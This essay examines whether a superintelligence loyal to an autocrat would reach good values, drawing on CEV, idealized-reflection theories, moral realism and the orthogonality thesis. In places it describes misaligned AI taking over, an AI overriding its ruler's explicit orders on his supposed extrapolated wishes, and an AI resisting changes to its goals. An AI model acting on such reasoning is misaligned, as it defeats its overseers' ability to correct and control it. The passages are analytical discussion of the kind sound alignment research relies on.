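# Would a superintelligence aligned to an autocrat still arrive at good values?

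## What does the argument say?

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human in practically every field. Nobody has built one yet, but several companies are trying to, and much of the research on making one safe aims to ensure that it reliably does what the people in charge of it want. The person in charge could be an autocrat, a ruler whom no election, court or rival body can effectively overrule. In 2025 and 2026, a number of writers on AI considered what would become of the world in that case. Some of them answered that it would probably turn out well, perhaps very well, once the ruler had had enough time to think.

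Suppose a president-for-life seizes his country's leading AI laboratory and has its engineers make their superintelligence entirely loyal to him. *Alignment to Evil*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how an authoritarian who realizes what a laboratory is about to build could use the army and police to take it over. Within a few years, the system has disarmed every other state and found every plot within his regime. Factories run without workers, so he no longer depends on anyone's labour. The system has cured his diseases and can keep him alive for as long as he likes. He can ask it any question and get a true answer, including what he would think of his life's work if he understood it better. The argument is about what he would then do with the next thousand years and all the stars his machines can reach.

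The optimistic answer rests on six premises.

1. The superintelligence does what the ruler wants.
2. Total security removes the reasons for cruelty that come from clinging to power.
3. The ruler reflects on what he values.
4. Reflection leads him to good values.
5. He acts on them.
6. A misaligned AI would not get there.

If all six hold, the world does much better under the dictator's machine than under a machine with aims of its own. But each can fail separately. Someone who gave each of the first five an 80 percent chance, given the ones before it, would give the whole chain about a one in three chance of holding.

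Most of this debate assumes premise 1. An AI is aligned to a ruler when it reliably tries to do what the ruler wants, whatever that is. A system that starves a province on the ruler's orders is aligned to him, so calling an AI "aligned" does not mean it is good. A misaligned AI pursues aims that its makers did not intend and would not accept. It might try to cover planets with some pattern that its training happened to reward.

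Premise 2 relies on the idea that dictators do much of what they do out of fear or need. A ruler has a reason to kill his generals if he expects them to depose him, and to keep using forced labour if he lives off it. A loyal superintelligence removes both reasons. It doesn't remove the motive for cruelty that someone enjoys or believes the victim deserves, so premise 2 can at most deal with fear and need, leaving other motives to the later premises.

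"Reflects", in premise 3, refers to idealized reflection, the process of working out what someone would value if they knew more, reasoned better and had unlimited time to think. What a person would want at the end of this process is their extrapolated volition. (Many writers loosely call this the person's "CEV", after coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that acts on what humanity's extrapolated volitions agree on.) On a small scale, a man who has campaigned for years to have a river dammed might learn that the dam would flood his daughter's village, and realise that he only ever wanted cheap electricity. With a superintelligence's help, the ruler could go through centuries of such corrections himself, or he could tell the system to work out what he would end up valuing and act on that immediately. But he would have to choose to do one of these, and nobody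 could force him to.

Premise 5 is easy to overlook. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse for Forethought, a group that studies how the arrival of advanced AI could go, draws a distinction that bears on it. In the essay's example, Alice helps the poor and believes that this is the best thing to do. She may be someone who would carry on exactly as before if she learned that something else was better, or she may want to do whatever is best and would change course. Philosophers call the second attitude, wanting the good as such, motivation *de dicto*. A ruler who loves his nation's greatness and happens to think it good for the world has only the first attitude, so he may not care if he learns that it does the world no good.

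### Moral truth or human nature

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which people believe for two quite different reasons. Both reasons are claims about convergence, meaning that reflection leads from different starting values to the same or nearly the same values.

One reason is moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If it is right, "it is wrong to torture people for fun" could be true even if everybody approved of such torture, much as a theorem is true whether or not anyone has proved it. A ruler who reflected well enough would then find the moral truths for the same reason he would find the theorems. An alien or an AI that reflected equally well should find them too, because the argument doesn't depend on the ruler being human.

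The other reason is open to moral antirealists, who think no moral claims are true independently of what people think or want. On their view, reflection can't discover moral truths outside us, so if humans converge, it is because they start with nearly the same values. Almost all of them, including the dictator, love somebody, dislike pain and enjoy company. A species descended from solitary predators would start with different values, as would an AI whose wants came from training, and there is no reason to expect either to end up with ours.

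Forethought suggests that readers who find talk of moral truth confused can treat the question as a prediction about who would agree under the right conditions. Beings from very different starting points, including aliens and AIs, might all come to agree. Agreement might instead be limited to beings who start close together, so that humans converge with each other and with nobody else. Or there might be almost no agreement, even among humans. Readers can then ask separately whether they would endorse the values those beings agreed on.

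Put this way, the argument has trouble with premise 6, the claim that a misaligned AI would not arrive at good values. If every mind that reflects is drawn to moral truth, the misaligned AI should be too, and the dictator loses his advantage over it. Many AI researchers would deny that minds are drawn to moral truth in this way, because they accept the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A realist could partly agree and say that the AI would learn what is right but not care. But the same might be true of the dictator. To keep premise 6, the realist has to explain why moral knowledge would motivate the dictator but not the AI.

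The appeal to human nature does not have this problem, since it lets the optimist say that a human would arrive at good values and an AI would not. It relies on the prediction that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs. MacAskill and Moorhouse say this prediction is common, but they find it less plausible than either no convergence or convergence among all minds. They argue that good futures are a small target, and that the preferences humans share are too unspecific to lead different people to it. Something in the world itself would have to do that, such as much stronger arguments for the right moral view than for the others, and it should also work on aliens and AIs. If they are right, either minds don't converge and premise 4 fails, or all minds converge and premise 6 is in doubt.

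That is a serious objection, but it depends on how small the target is.

### Better than nothing, or nearly the best

Optimists about the dictator may draw a weak conclusion, that the future he creates would be better than an empty universe or one devoted to inhuman aims, or a strong one, that it would come close to the best future anyone could achieve. The strong conclusion claims far more. Suppose a few thousand planets are home to healthy and fairly contented people who celebrate the ruler's birthday, may not criticise him, and have never thought to ask whether the digital minds that do their work can suffer. That future may well be better than an empty universe, but few people would call it close to the best achievable.

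Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, defends only the weak conclusion in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (2026), without assuming moral realism. The weak conclusion may not need convergence at all. A commenter under *Alignment to Evil* argues that even a tiny interest in other people's well-being could produce huge amounts of it, because the ruler would only have to tell the AI to see to it. Billions of people could then live well under a ruler who is vain, lazy and mostly selfish, and who skips the centuries of reflection. Another commenter replies that a tiny interest in other people's suffering would have an equally large effect. So the weak conclusion is easier to reach than the strong one, but it could still be false, because a universe with enough suffering in it is worse than an empty one.

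The strong conclusion requires more than a little goodwill. Forethought assumes that only a narrow range of futures capture most of the achievable value. Such futures could still be likely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers were trying to build them. The outcome depends on whether whoever is in control is trying to bring about one of these futures and knows what it would look like.

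MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "WAM-convergence" (widespread, accurate and motivational convergence) for the situation in which this would generally happen. It means that, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand correctly what makes the future good and would be significantly motivated to bring it about, in the sense of wanting the good as such. Conditions are "reasonably good" if nothing prevents a very good future when most people want one. One possible obstacle is an early lock-in, in which values or institutions are fixed so that later generations cannot change them.

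MacAskill and Moorhouse then remark that if this idea is right, "even a global dictatorship could have a good chance" of bringing about a future with most of the achievable value. The dictator would work out what is truly valuable (accuracy, premise 4), come to want it (motivation, premise 5), and mostly succeed in getting it. They add that a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed this, though they give no count. If convergence were also widespread, it would matter much less who had seized power. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves think WAM-convergence is unlikely.

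Sceptics reply that reflection starts from the ruler's own interests and follows the ruler's standards of what counts as a good reason, so different rulers would arrive at different values, some of them terrible. A ruler whom nobody can overrule may also never reflect, or may ignore the result.

### The decision that depends on it

This question matters in practice because the companies and governments that build AI have to decide how much risk of a misaligned AI to accept to stop an autocracy from building superintelligence first. Going faster makes it less likely that the autocracy is first, but leaves less time to make the system safe.

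Anthropic, a leading AI company, argues in a paper on the United States and China in 2028 that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) favored slowing the pace, but still warned that not building the technology could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. Habryka objects to people who would rather race China than slow down and risk an AI aligned to Xi Jinping.

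Whether racing is better than slowing down depends partly on how good the autocrat's future would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the future a democracy would bring about is worth 100 and the future under a misaligned AI is worth 0. If racing carries a 20 percent chance of a misaligned AI and the democracy otherwise wins, racing is worth 80. If slowing down cuts that chance to 10 percent but gives an autocrat with a loyal superintelligence a 30 percent chance of arriving first, the democracy still wins 60 percent of the time. Slowing down is then worth 60 plus 30 percent of the value of the autocrat's future. That total is 87 if the autocrat's future is worth 90, but only 63 if it is worth 10. Slowing down is the better policy if the autocrat's future is worth more than about 67.

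With these numbers, someone who accepts only the weak conclusion could still have reason to race, since a future can be better than nothing and still fall well below 67. The weak conclusion would be enough to justify slowing down only if doing so reduced the risk of a misaligned AI by at least as much as it raised the risk of an autocrat. People also dispute where these outcomes belong on the scale. One commenter on *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* expects a future under Putin to be worse than extinction, which would put it below zero. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* raises the possibility that the misaligned AI does not belong at the bottom.

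## How would a superintelligence work out what a ruler would want on reflection?

People often ask for things that they wouldn't want if they knew more. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it's in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to take box A but his "volition" is to take box B, because he chose A only to get the diamond.

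A superintelligence could treat a ruler's wishes in the same way, with many more corrections. Suppose he wants to expel a minority from his capital because he believes that hundreds of its members spied for the enemy in the last war. The AI first corrects his false belief about the number of spies, since the archives show only two. It then supplies facts he lacks, such as what happens to expelled families in winter and how many of the city's doctors would have to leave. Next it corrects his error in reasoning, which is to blame forty thousand people for what two of them did.

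He may then drop the plan. Or he may find that he still wants these people gone, and that the spying was never his real reason. So the process has to let him revise his values as well. He can look at where his hatred came from and ask whether he wants to keep it. Any change in his values may open him to arguments that didn't persuade him before, so the AI repeats the whole process until nothing more changes, if that ever happens.

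Yudkowsky considers a similar case in which Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated less, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition. This conclusion depends on Fred wanting to be rid of his hatred, and a ruler who is proud of his hatred may not want that.

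The ruler need not do the reflecting himself. In a comment on the LessWrong essay *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky describes how an AI could calculate the result. The AI watches a person and builds a model that predicts his decisions. Suppose he is about to drink a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. An accurate model predicts that he will drink it. But if the AI can separate what he wants from what he believes, it can replace his beliefs with its own, run the model again and find that he would choose water. Yudkowsky admits that human minds are messy and that extracting a consistent set of wants from such a model is hard.

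### What changes when only one person counts

CEV applies this process to everyone alive, and the AI acts only where the results agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives the example of a world in which nearly everybody would, on reflection, not want to be turned into paperclips, but people never agree about pizza toppings. The AI would prevent people from being turned into paperclips but would not intervene over pizza toppings. Yudkowsky suggests considering how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of people might counter a weak and confused one held by 60 percent. He also suggests that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about.

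Extrapolating a single ruler removes this filter. Under CEV, one man's wish to see a minority suffer would conflict with the wishes of everyone who objected, including the minority. If the AI extrapolates only him, only his own other wishes can conflict with it. CEV also models people as they would be if they had matured together, because Yudkowsky thinks other people are part of what makes us nicer. An AI could model the ruler among people who argue with him, but it could just as well model him alone. So even a convincing argument that humanity's CEV would be good wouldn't show that a dictator's extrapolated volition would be good.

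### Philosophical ancestors

Philosophers had described similar idealizations decades earlier, mostly to explain what makes something right, or good for someone. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. The observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine what everyone involved would experience. It is also consistent, free of passion and without any personal stake, but otherwise like a normal human being. Firth makes impartiality part of the observer's definition. A ruler's extrapolated self need not be impartial, and may still care more about his own son and his own glory than about anyone else's.

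Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), started from a person's own desires. In what he called cognitive psychotherapy, the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind and sees which desires survive. A man who has feared dogs since one bit him when he was four might lose the fear this way. Brandt had no list of approved desires, so even an ugly desire counts as rational if it survives.

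Peter Railton (1986) turned the informed self into an adviser. On this view, what is good for someone is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of him would want him to want in his actual situation. In Railton's example, a sick traveller called Lonnie longs for milk because he doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie, who isn't thirsty himself, would want the real Lonnie to want clear fluids.

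David Lewis (1989) holds that to value something is to want to want it, and that a thing is a value if we would be disposed to value it when we imagined it as fully as possible. Sobel notes in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that Lewis's idealized person needs an accurate imagination but doesn't need to know every truth.

Extrapolated volition is much closer to the theories of Brandt, Railton and Lewis than to Firth's. Correcting a dictator's beliefs and improving his imagination does not by itself make him the wise and impartial judge that "ideal reflection" may call to mind. The difference matters because a dictator who did become such a judge would probably do a lot of good.

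### Why the result depends on the procedure

A man says he values "heat in the mouth". He has only ever eaten chilli in hot stew, so the burn and the warmth have always come together. Then he learns that they are different things, because chilli sets off nerve endings that also respond to scalding temperatures but doesn't warm anything. He might decide that he valued the burn and be happy with a chilled chilli salad, or that he valued the warmth and take to hot milk. The facts don't settle which he valued, because he had no preference between them before he knew they were different.

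What the AI does next could determine whether the ruler ends up loving spice or warmth. If it serves him the cold salad first, he may conclude that he always loved the burn and find hot milk a poor substitute. Starting with hot milk on a winter night might have the opposite effect. The AI could instead measure which gives him more pleasure, or ask which he would miss more, but these tests might give different results. He would know exactly the same facts whichever he ended up loving.

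In the same way, a ruler may treat two separable things as a single value. He may love "the greatness of the nation", which in his experience has always meant both that its citizens prosper and that its neighbours fear it. With a superintelligence he could have either without the other. The superintelligence might fill the galaxy with happy families or with fortresses, depending on whether it began extrapolating from happy families or from victory parades.

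The choice of material matters as well as its order. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert him too may regard it as brainwashing, though he would regard it as an insight after reading it. Somebody has to decide whether the reflection process includes the novel, and the altruist's decision would depend on whether he had already read it.

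The AI also needs a way to handle contradictory wishes. Arbital describes a person who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI could give him whatever he picks when he sees all three together, or whatever he enjoys most. It could also tell him that his preferences run in a circle and ask what he wants done about it, but his answer might depend on how the AI explained the problem. Any of these methods would do for pizza, but a ruler who wants to be merciful, to be feared and to keep every promise he has made, including his threats, could become a quite different person depending on which method the AI used.

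Extrapolating a ruler's wishes also requires deciding how much he may change. Yudkowsky calls the gap between the present person and the extrapolated one "distance". At a short distance, the present person would agree with the result as soon as it was explained to him, while at a long one he would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky would trust distant selves more when they warn against something than when they demand it. If our distant selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, that is a reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill our lives with them. A tight limit on distance would keep the result recognizably the ruler's, but would also preserve many of his prejudices. Loosening the limit would leave more room for improvement, but give him less reason to accept the result as his own.

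Under CEV, programmers would choose a starting procedure, which could rewrite itself in whatever way people would want on reflection. Yudkowsky hopes that this rewriting makes the first version less important, but grants that different starting points might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard. In an autocracy, the starting procedure would come from the ruler or from engineers who answer to him. He could tell them to exempt his religion and his family's right to rule from this reflection.

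These problems would not undermine the optimist's view if every reasonable procedure led to good values. But that claim is stronger than the claim that a ruler *could* reach good values by reflecting, because it has to hold for the procedures a ruler would be likely to choose.

### Objections to idealizing people

David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the full-information approach "unworkable". To compare all the lives open to her, a fully informed person would have to know what each is like from the inside. But some experiences change or prevent others. Someone who remembers a hundred first kisses can't know what one is like for a person who has never kissed anybody. If she forgot each life before trying the next, she couldn't compare them, and if all the memories came back at the end, each would affect how she saw the rest. A ruler trying to learn what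 it is like to live under him faces a similar problem, because it is hard for a man who remembers commanding the secret police to feel a villager's fear of them.

*Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post on Sobel's paper, answers that the objection only works if the informed self must never make a mistake. People compare ice cream flavours well enough without a perfect method, and rough comparisons of lives might be good enough too. Yudkowsky answers that the AI should judge possible experiences by the person's current values, and needn't adopt the feelings of every self it models. A version of Yudkowsky addicted to heroin would think heroin a wonderful idea, but that is no reason to give the real one any. I think this is the better reply, but it weakens the optimist's case, because the more the AI relies on a ruler's current values, the less it can do to improve them.

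Connie Rosati (1995) asked why the informed self should have any authority over the actual one. Taking in a lot of information can require a different personality, and after enough changes the informed self may be a stranger to the actual one. If the ruler could grasp his prisoners' suffering only after the AI made him more compassionate, his decision to free them might owe more to the added compassion than to anything he already cared about. One reply is to idealize the person less, as Lewis does. Sobel added in a later paper that something can suit a person who doesn't yet want it, as butter pecan ice cream suits someone who would like it if he tried it. This point applies when something in the actual person responds to the new information, but it would not justify the AI in supplying the response.

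David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) raises the more basic problem of why idealized desires should count for more than actual ones. Correcting someone's desires makes sense if they are supposed to track some independent truth about what is good, just as changing a watch's batteries makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading *made* it three o'clock, there would be nothing to improve. But Brandt, Railton and Lewis hold that a person's idealized desires make things good for him, so they need another reason to prefer those desires to the ones he has now.

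Sobel replies that the corrections show the ruler what his options are really like, which doesn't depend on him, so they require no independent truth about value. For example, a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing how unhappy they would be together, doesn't want that marriage as it would really be. Enoch also concedes that the objection has little force against philosophers who openly propose revising our ordinary idea of value. Sobel's reply seems right to me, but it justifies only modest idealization. It lets the AI show the ruler exactly what his prison camps are like. If he sees them clearly and still wants them, he wants them as they are, and the reply gives no reason to correct him further.

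Carlsmith objects that we have no way to tell which reflection procedure is the right one. Full information is not a neutral choice, because a being that had it would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith imagines such a version of himself who prefers strange patterns of light to a world of happy puppies and can't explain why. Full information also doesn't determine how to settle conflicts between values. The person's present views about how to reflect could settle them, but he may be torn about those views too, or wrong. Appealing to what he would think about it after reflection is circular, and a brainwashed person may sincerely approve of the brainwashing.

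The most promising answer, which Carlsmith also considers, is to accept some vagueness. Some people are clearly bald, even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a person bald. Similarly, it may be clear that none of a person's plausible idealized selves would want to spend their life eating bricks. If all of them reject something, that is good evidence that the person would be wrong to pursue it. An AI could therefore conclude with some confidence that a ruler would regret burning down his own library, but there might be no single answer to what he would want to do with a galaxy.

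Carlsmith concludes that people are free to reject their idealized selves. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and Carlsmith's answer is that the friend wouldn't have to follow it. By the same reasoning, a ruler who starts out more like Voldemort wouldn't have to follow a saintly idealized self.

### Obeying, advising and extrapolating

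An AI could try to do what its ruler wants in three ways. Suppose he orders the expulsion of the minority, and the AI predicts that he would be ashamed of the order if he understood it better. An obedient AI carries out the order. An adviser first tells him about the two spies, the families and his probable shame, but goes ahead if he insists. An AI that acts on his extrapolated volition doesn't expel anyone, even if he insists.

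If the AI simply obeys the ruler, the outcome depends on his current values, and the optimist's argument doesn't apply unless he reflects on his own. If the AI advises him, the argument applies only if he listens. So the optimist needs either an AI that acts on what the ruler would want on reflection or a ruler who takes advice about what he should value.

Yudkowsky is uneasy about both obeying people and overriding them. He thinks nobody should believe a human politician who claims to be following Fred's true volition while Fred protests. But a genie doesn't help Fred either if it warns him that a wish is fatal and then grants it because he told it to stop talking back. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between killing someone that way and shooting him. The best argument for letting a superintelligence overrule Fred is that it might predict his regrets far more reliably than any politician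 could.

But a dictator would have to accept a machine that overrules him. He might do so if he could see the result first and veto it, which would in effect turn the extrapolating AI back into an adviser. Yudkowsky considers a similar check for CEV and points out that much about the America of 2000 would have horrified Americans in 1800. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of ancient Greeks who are appalled that their extrapolated wishes include no glorious deaths in battle. A ruler who previews a future with his statues gone and the minority running his capital may decide that the machine is broken and tell his engineers to fix it. He is more likely to do this the more his values would have improved.

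## If there are moral truths, would a ruler's superintelligence find and follow them?

A moral realist can answer the worry that a ruler's final values would depend on the order in which he saw things. If there are moral truths, it should not matter whether the AI shows him happy families or victory parades first, just as adding a column of figures from the top or the bottom gives the same total if there are no mistakes. If two procedures led to opposite values, at least one must be unsound, and a superintelligence could look for the mistake.

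The argument from moral truth to a good future under a dictator rests on three claims: moral truths exist, better reasoning finds them, and whoever finds them wants to act on them. Most philosophers accept or lean toward the first. Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* polled 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62 percent of those who answered the question on moral realism accept it or lean toward it, and 26 percent favour antirealism. But a philosopher can believe that moral truths exist and still think nobody will ever find them.

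### Would better reasoning find the truth?

Derek Parfit defended the second claim in *On What Matters* (2011). He was troubled that able philosophers still disagreed after spending their lives on ethics, because we would expect such disagreement if there were no moral truths to discover. But he thought people would mostly agree if they knew the relevant facts, meant the same things by their words and were free of distorting influences.

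Parfit's main evidence came from three traditions of moral theory. Kantians, in his version, look for principles that everyone could rationally want everyone to accept. Consequentialists look for the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them. Contractualists look for principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit argued that the best versions of these theories all lead to the same principles, and he compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain on different sides.

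Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, grants that the three theories may agree about which acts are right, but objects that they still disagree about why. A consequentialist might condemn slavery because of the misery it causes, and a Kantian because nobody could rationally want everyone to accept it. Baumann compares them to rival scientific theories that fit exactly the same evidence. Some philosophers take the existence of such rivals as grounds for doubting that science describes reality. This weakens Parfit's case for realism but makes little difference to how a ruler would behave. If he did everything the three theories agree on, his subjects would be equally well off whichever explanation was correct.

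A ruler is more likely to dispute one of Parfit's premises. Parfit assumes that everyone has a reason to want whatever is best from an impartial point of view, and that nothing else, including self-interest, decisively outweighs it. A ruler who would lose his palaces in that outcome may disagree. Parfit could reply that the ruler has this reason whether or not he feels it, just as a man with a dangerous lump has a reason to see a doctor even if he doesn't want to go. But a reason the ruler doesn't feel won't lead him to release any prisoners.

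Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) argues that there are moral truths only if fully rational creatures would converge in what they want as well as in what they believe. Moral argument tends to produce agreement, and people have settled disputes, such as the one over slavery, that once looked as hopeless as today's. Smith thinks the best explanation is that we are converging on moral truths that are far from obvious. On his view, a ruler who became fully rational would want what any other fully rational person would want.

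Michael Huemer (2016) reads history in a similar way. Over thousands of years, and fastest in the last two centuries, opinion in almost every country has turned against slavery, torture, conquest and the subjection of women. Huemer thinks slavery ended because it was unjust and people came to see that it was. He argues that centuries of growing agreement should count as evidence for moral truth if centuries without any agreement would count as evidence against it.

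Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, replies that people can come to agree for reasons that have nothing to do with truth. They may admire a good speaker or be afraid to stand out, or they may belong to a conquered people who can no longer pass on their own views. Hassan cites a 1936 experiment in which people in a dark room watched a stationary spot of light that seemed to move. They saw quite different movements, but their answers became more alike when they had to describe them in front of a group.

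MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with modern values will find that history has been heading toward those values. They suggest that liberal societies may have spread their views because they were richer, or that countries may have adopted each other's morals to make trade easier and war less likely. They also note that much of this moral progress happened because slaves, women and workers campaigned for themselves. Chickens cannot campaign for themselves, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Digital minds might not do so either, because a company could design them never to complain.

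A superintelligence could greatly speed up moral progress if past progress came mainly from better arguments. But if rulers improved mainly because the people they mistreated put pressure on them, a ruler with a loyal superintelligence no longer faces that pressure. A moral realist can answer that many British opponents of the slave trade were in no danger of becoming slaves and gained nothing from ending it. So argument probably contributed to moral progress, but nobody knows how much.

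Some evidence also suggests that better reasoning might not remove all moral disagreements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes research by Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett on why some kinds of violence are more common among white Americans in the South than in the North. They trace the difference to a "culture of honor" in the South, which permits a harsh response to a small insult. Many settlers there came from herding societies, where a man with a reputation for revenge was less likely to lose his cattle. John Doris and his colleagues argue that neither Northerners nor Southerners are missing a fact that would change their minds.

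Doris's group calls this conclusion tentative because few of the people in question had examined their moral views systematically. Parfit thought it was too early to give up on agreement, even among philosophers, because people have done non-religious moral philosophy for only a short time. The second claim is about what would happen after far more reflection than anyone has done, so it could still be true. But the encyclopedia lists self-interest among the things that distort moral judgment, because people resist views that make their own conduct look wrong. An absolute ruler has more conduct to defend than most people, and correcting his factual beliefs would not remove his motive to defend it.

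### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Suppose the ruler keeps ten thousand servants and never lets them leave the palace grounds, and his superintelligence could prove to him that this is wrong. Whether the proof would help the servants depends on the third claim, that whoever finds the moral truth wants to act on it.

Internalists think that moral beliefs motivate people by themselves, so someone who believes stealing is wrong is at least somewhat more reluctant to steal. Externalists think that a person can sincerely believe stealing is wrong and be no more reluctant than before. On their view, the belief affects what he does only if he also wants to do what is right, and some people don't.

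The realist's route is most secure if realism and internalism are both true. In the PhilPapers results, 41 percent of philosophers favour internalism and 39 percent externalism. If philosophers' views on realism and internalism were unrelated, only about a quarter of them would accept both. The real share is probably smaller, because realists are more likely than others to be externalists (Dung 2024, *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*). Parfit, for example, did not think that moral beliefs necessarily motivate.

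MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that neither view should make us confident that people will act on the moral truth. If internalism is right, people may avoid learning truths that would make them act against their own interests. They suggest this may be why we dislike lectures about how much we ought to give to charity. The ruler could likewise tell the AI never to discuss what he owes his servants. If externalism is right, he could accept the whole proof and still not act on it, just as many people believe they ought to give more to charity and don't.

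An ordinary person can avoid an unwelcome truth only if he already suspects what it is. Otherwise he may read a book or meet a refugee and find that he can't go on as before. But the ruler can tell his superintelligence that he doesn't want his mind changed about anything important. It can then predict which facts and arguments would change his mind, and keep them from him. So a loyal AI could make moral ignorance much easier to maintain than it has ever been.

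The ruler need not give that order. He may be curious, or sure that the truth is on his side. Internalism then supports the optimist's case, because a ruler who believed the proof would feel some motivation to free the servants. That motivation could still be weak. Smokers who believe they ought to stop usually feel some motivation to do so, but may still smoke.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think people are more likely to agree on the right values and act on them if moral realism is true, because they see little reason for different people to arrive at exactly the same values without moral truths. The drawback is that if moral truth doesn't depend on what anyone wants, it may be very far from what people want now. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to strike most of us as weird and even alien.

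Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, illustrates how alien moral truths could be. He imagines a superintelligence that can take the perspective of every other being, and sees no more reason for it to favour humans than to favour Aryans. He doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want meat-eating apes like us to go on existing in our present form. A ruler who had agreed to do whatever was right might change his mind if he learned that this meant replacing his nation and his grandchildren with happier beings.

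The AI could take the ruler through the argument one step at a time. Forethought doubts that this would usually work, and compares it to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. An argument that would convince someone after a million years of thought, with a better brain, may not convince the ruler now. He would have to trust the person he could become more than his own current reaction, and most people don't seem to do that.

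### Why intelligence need not bring good aims

A ruler's superintelligence would be the first to find any moral truths. It would not have to act on them if the orthogonality thesis is true, though some people expect that it would do so of its own accord. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A system could have enormous skill of this kind and use all of it to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

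The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that superintelligences will usually have strange goals. It is also compatible with moral realism. Bostrom argues that even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understood them would have to act on them, an AI might plan brilliantly while lacking the faculty needed to fully understand them. He illustrates the gap between intelligence and full rationality with a character of Parfit's who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The character would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit thinks he is irrational, but he might still be excellent at planning how to move his pain to Tuesdays.

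The same distinction limits Smith's argument, which is about creatures who are *fully rational* in a sense that includes having the right desires. Making a ruler or an AI better at planning doesn't make either fully rational in that sense.

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways greater intelligence might improve an AI's behaviour. It might treat people well because doing so serves its goals, it might acquire a lasting benevolent disposition, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that none of these can be relied on unless designers deliberately build for them. Joshua Fox explains in the wiki entry *Benevolence* that kindness benefits an agent when others can return it or punish its absence, and humans could do neither to a vastly more powerful AI. People who are kind for the sake of rewards do sometimes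 come to value kindness itself. But an AI would have a reason to resist such a change, since an agent that adopts new goals is less likely to achieve its present ones.

Lincoln Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, objects that humans don't always treat the weak as this reasoning predicts. The animal rights movement has grown even though animals can't reward or punish us as equals could. This shows that benevolence can extend beyond those who can repay it, at least in a species that already feels sympathy, but not that intelligence produces the sympathy. Humans have also used their intelligence to build factory farms.

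Peter Railton suggests that an agent learns what matters morally in much the same way as it learns everything else, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If so, it might be hard to build a superintelligence that is bad at ethics. Dung accepts that a superintelligence might be the best moral reasoner in the world. But if all it wants is to make paperclips, it can argue expertly that it should spare us and still turn us into paperclips, because the argument doesn't help it make more of them.

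Olle Häggström offers a more direct argument against the orthogonality thesis. If there are knowable moral truths, a superintelligence would know them, and if internalism is true, it would be motivated to act on them. Dung replies that this misreads internalism, which is a view about what counts as a moral belief. Strict internalists don't deny that a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice while being completely indifferent to right and wrong, but they say that when she calls something "wrong", she isn't making a moral judgment. Their view likewise allows for an AI that says "killing is wrong" while killing everyone, and implies only that the AI isn't making a moral judgment.

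The reply applies equally well to the dictator. If he can follow every step of a moral proof but doesn't care about the result, internalism may only mean that philosophers shouldn't say he believes it, and it doesn't guarantee that he will care.

Like the professor, an AI aligned to a ruler may know as a fact that keeping the servants is wrong, but it tries to do whatever the ruler wants. Whether it obeys him, advises him or acts on his extrapolated volition, the moral truth affects the servants only through what he wants or would want.

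### If truth moves every mind, it moves the misaligned AI

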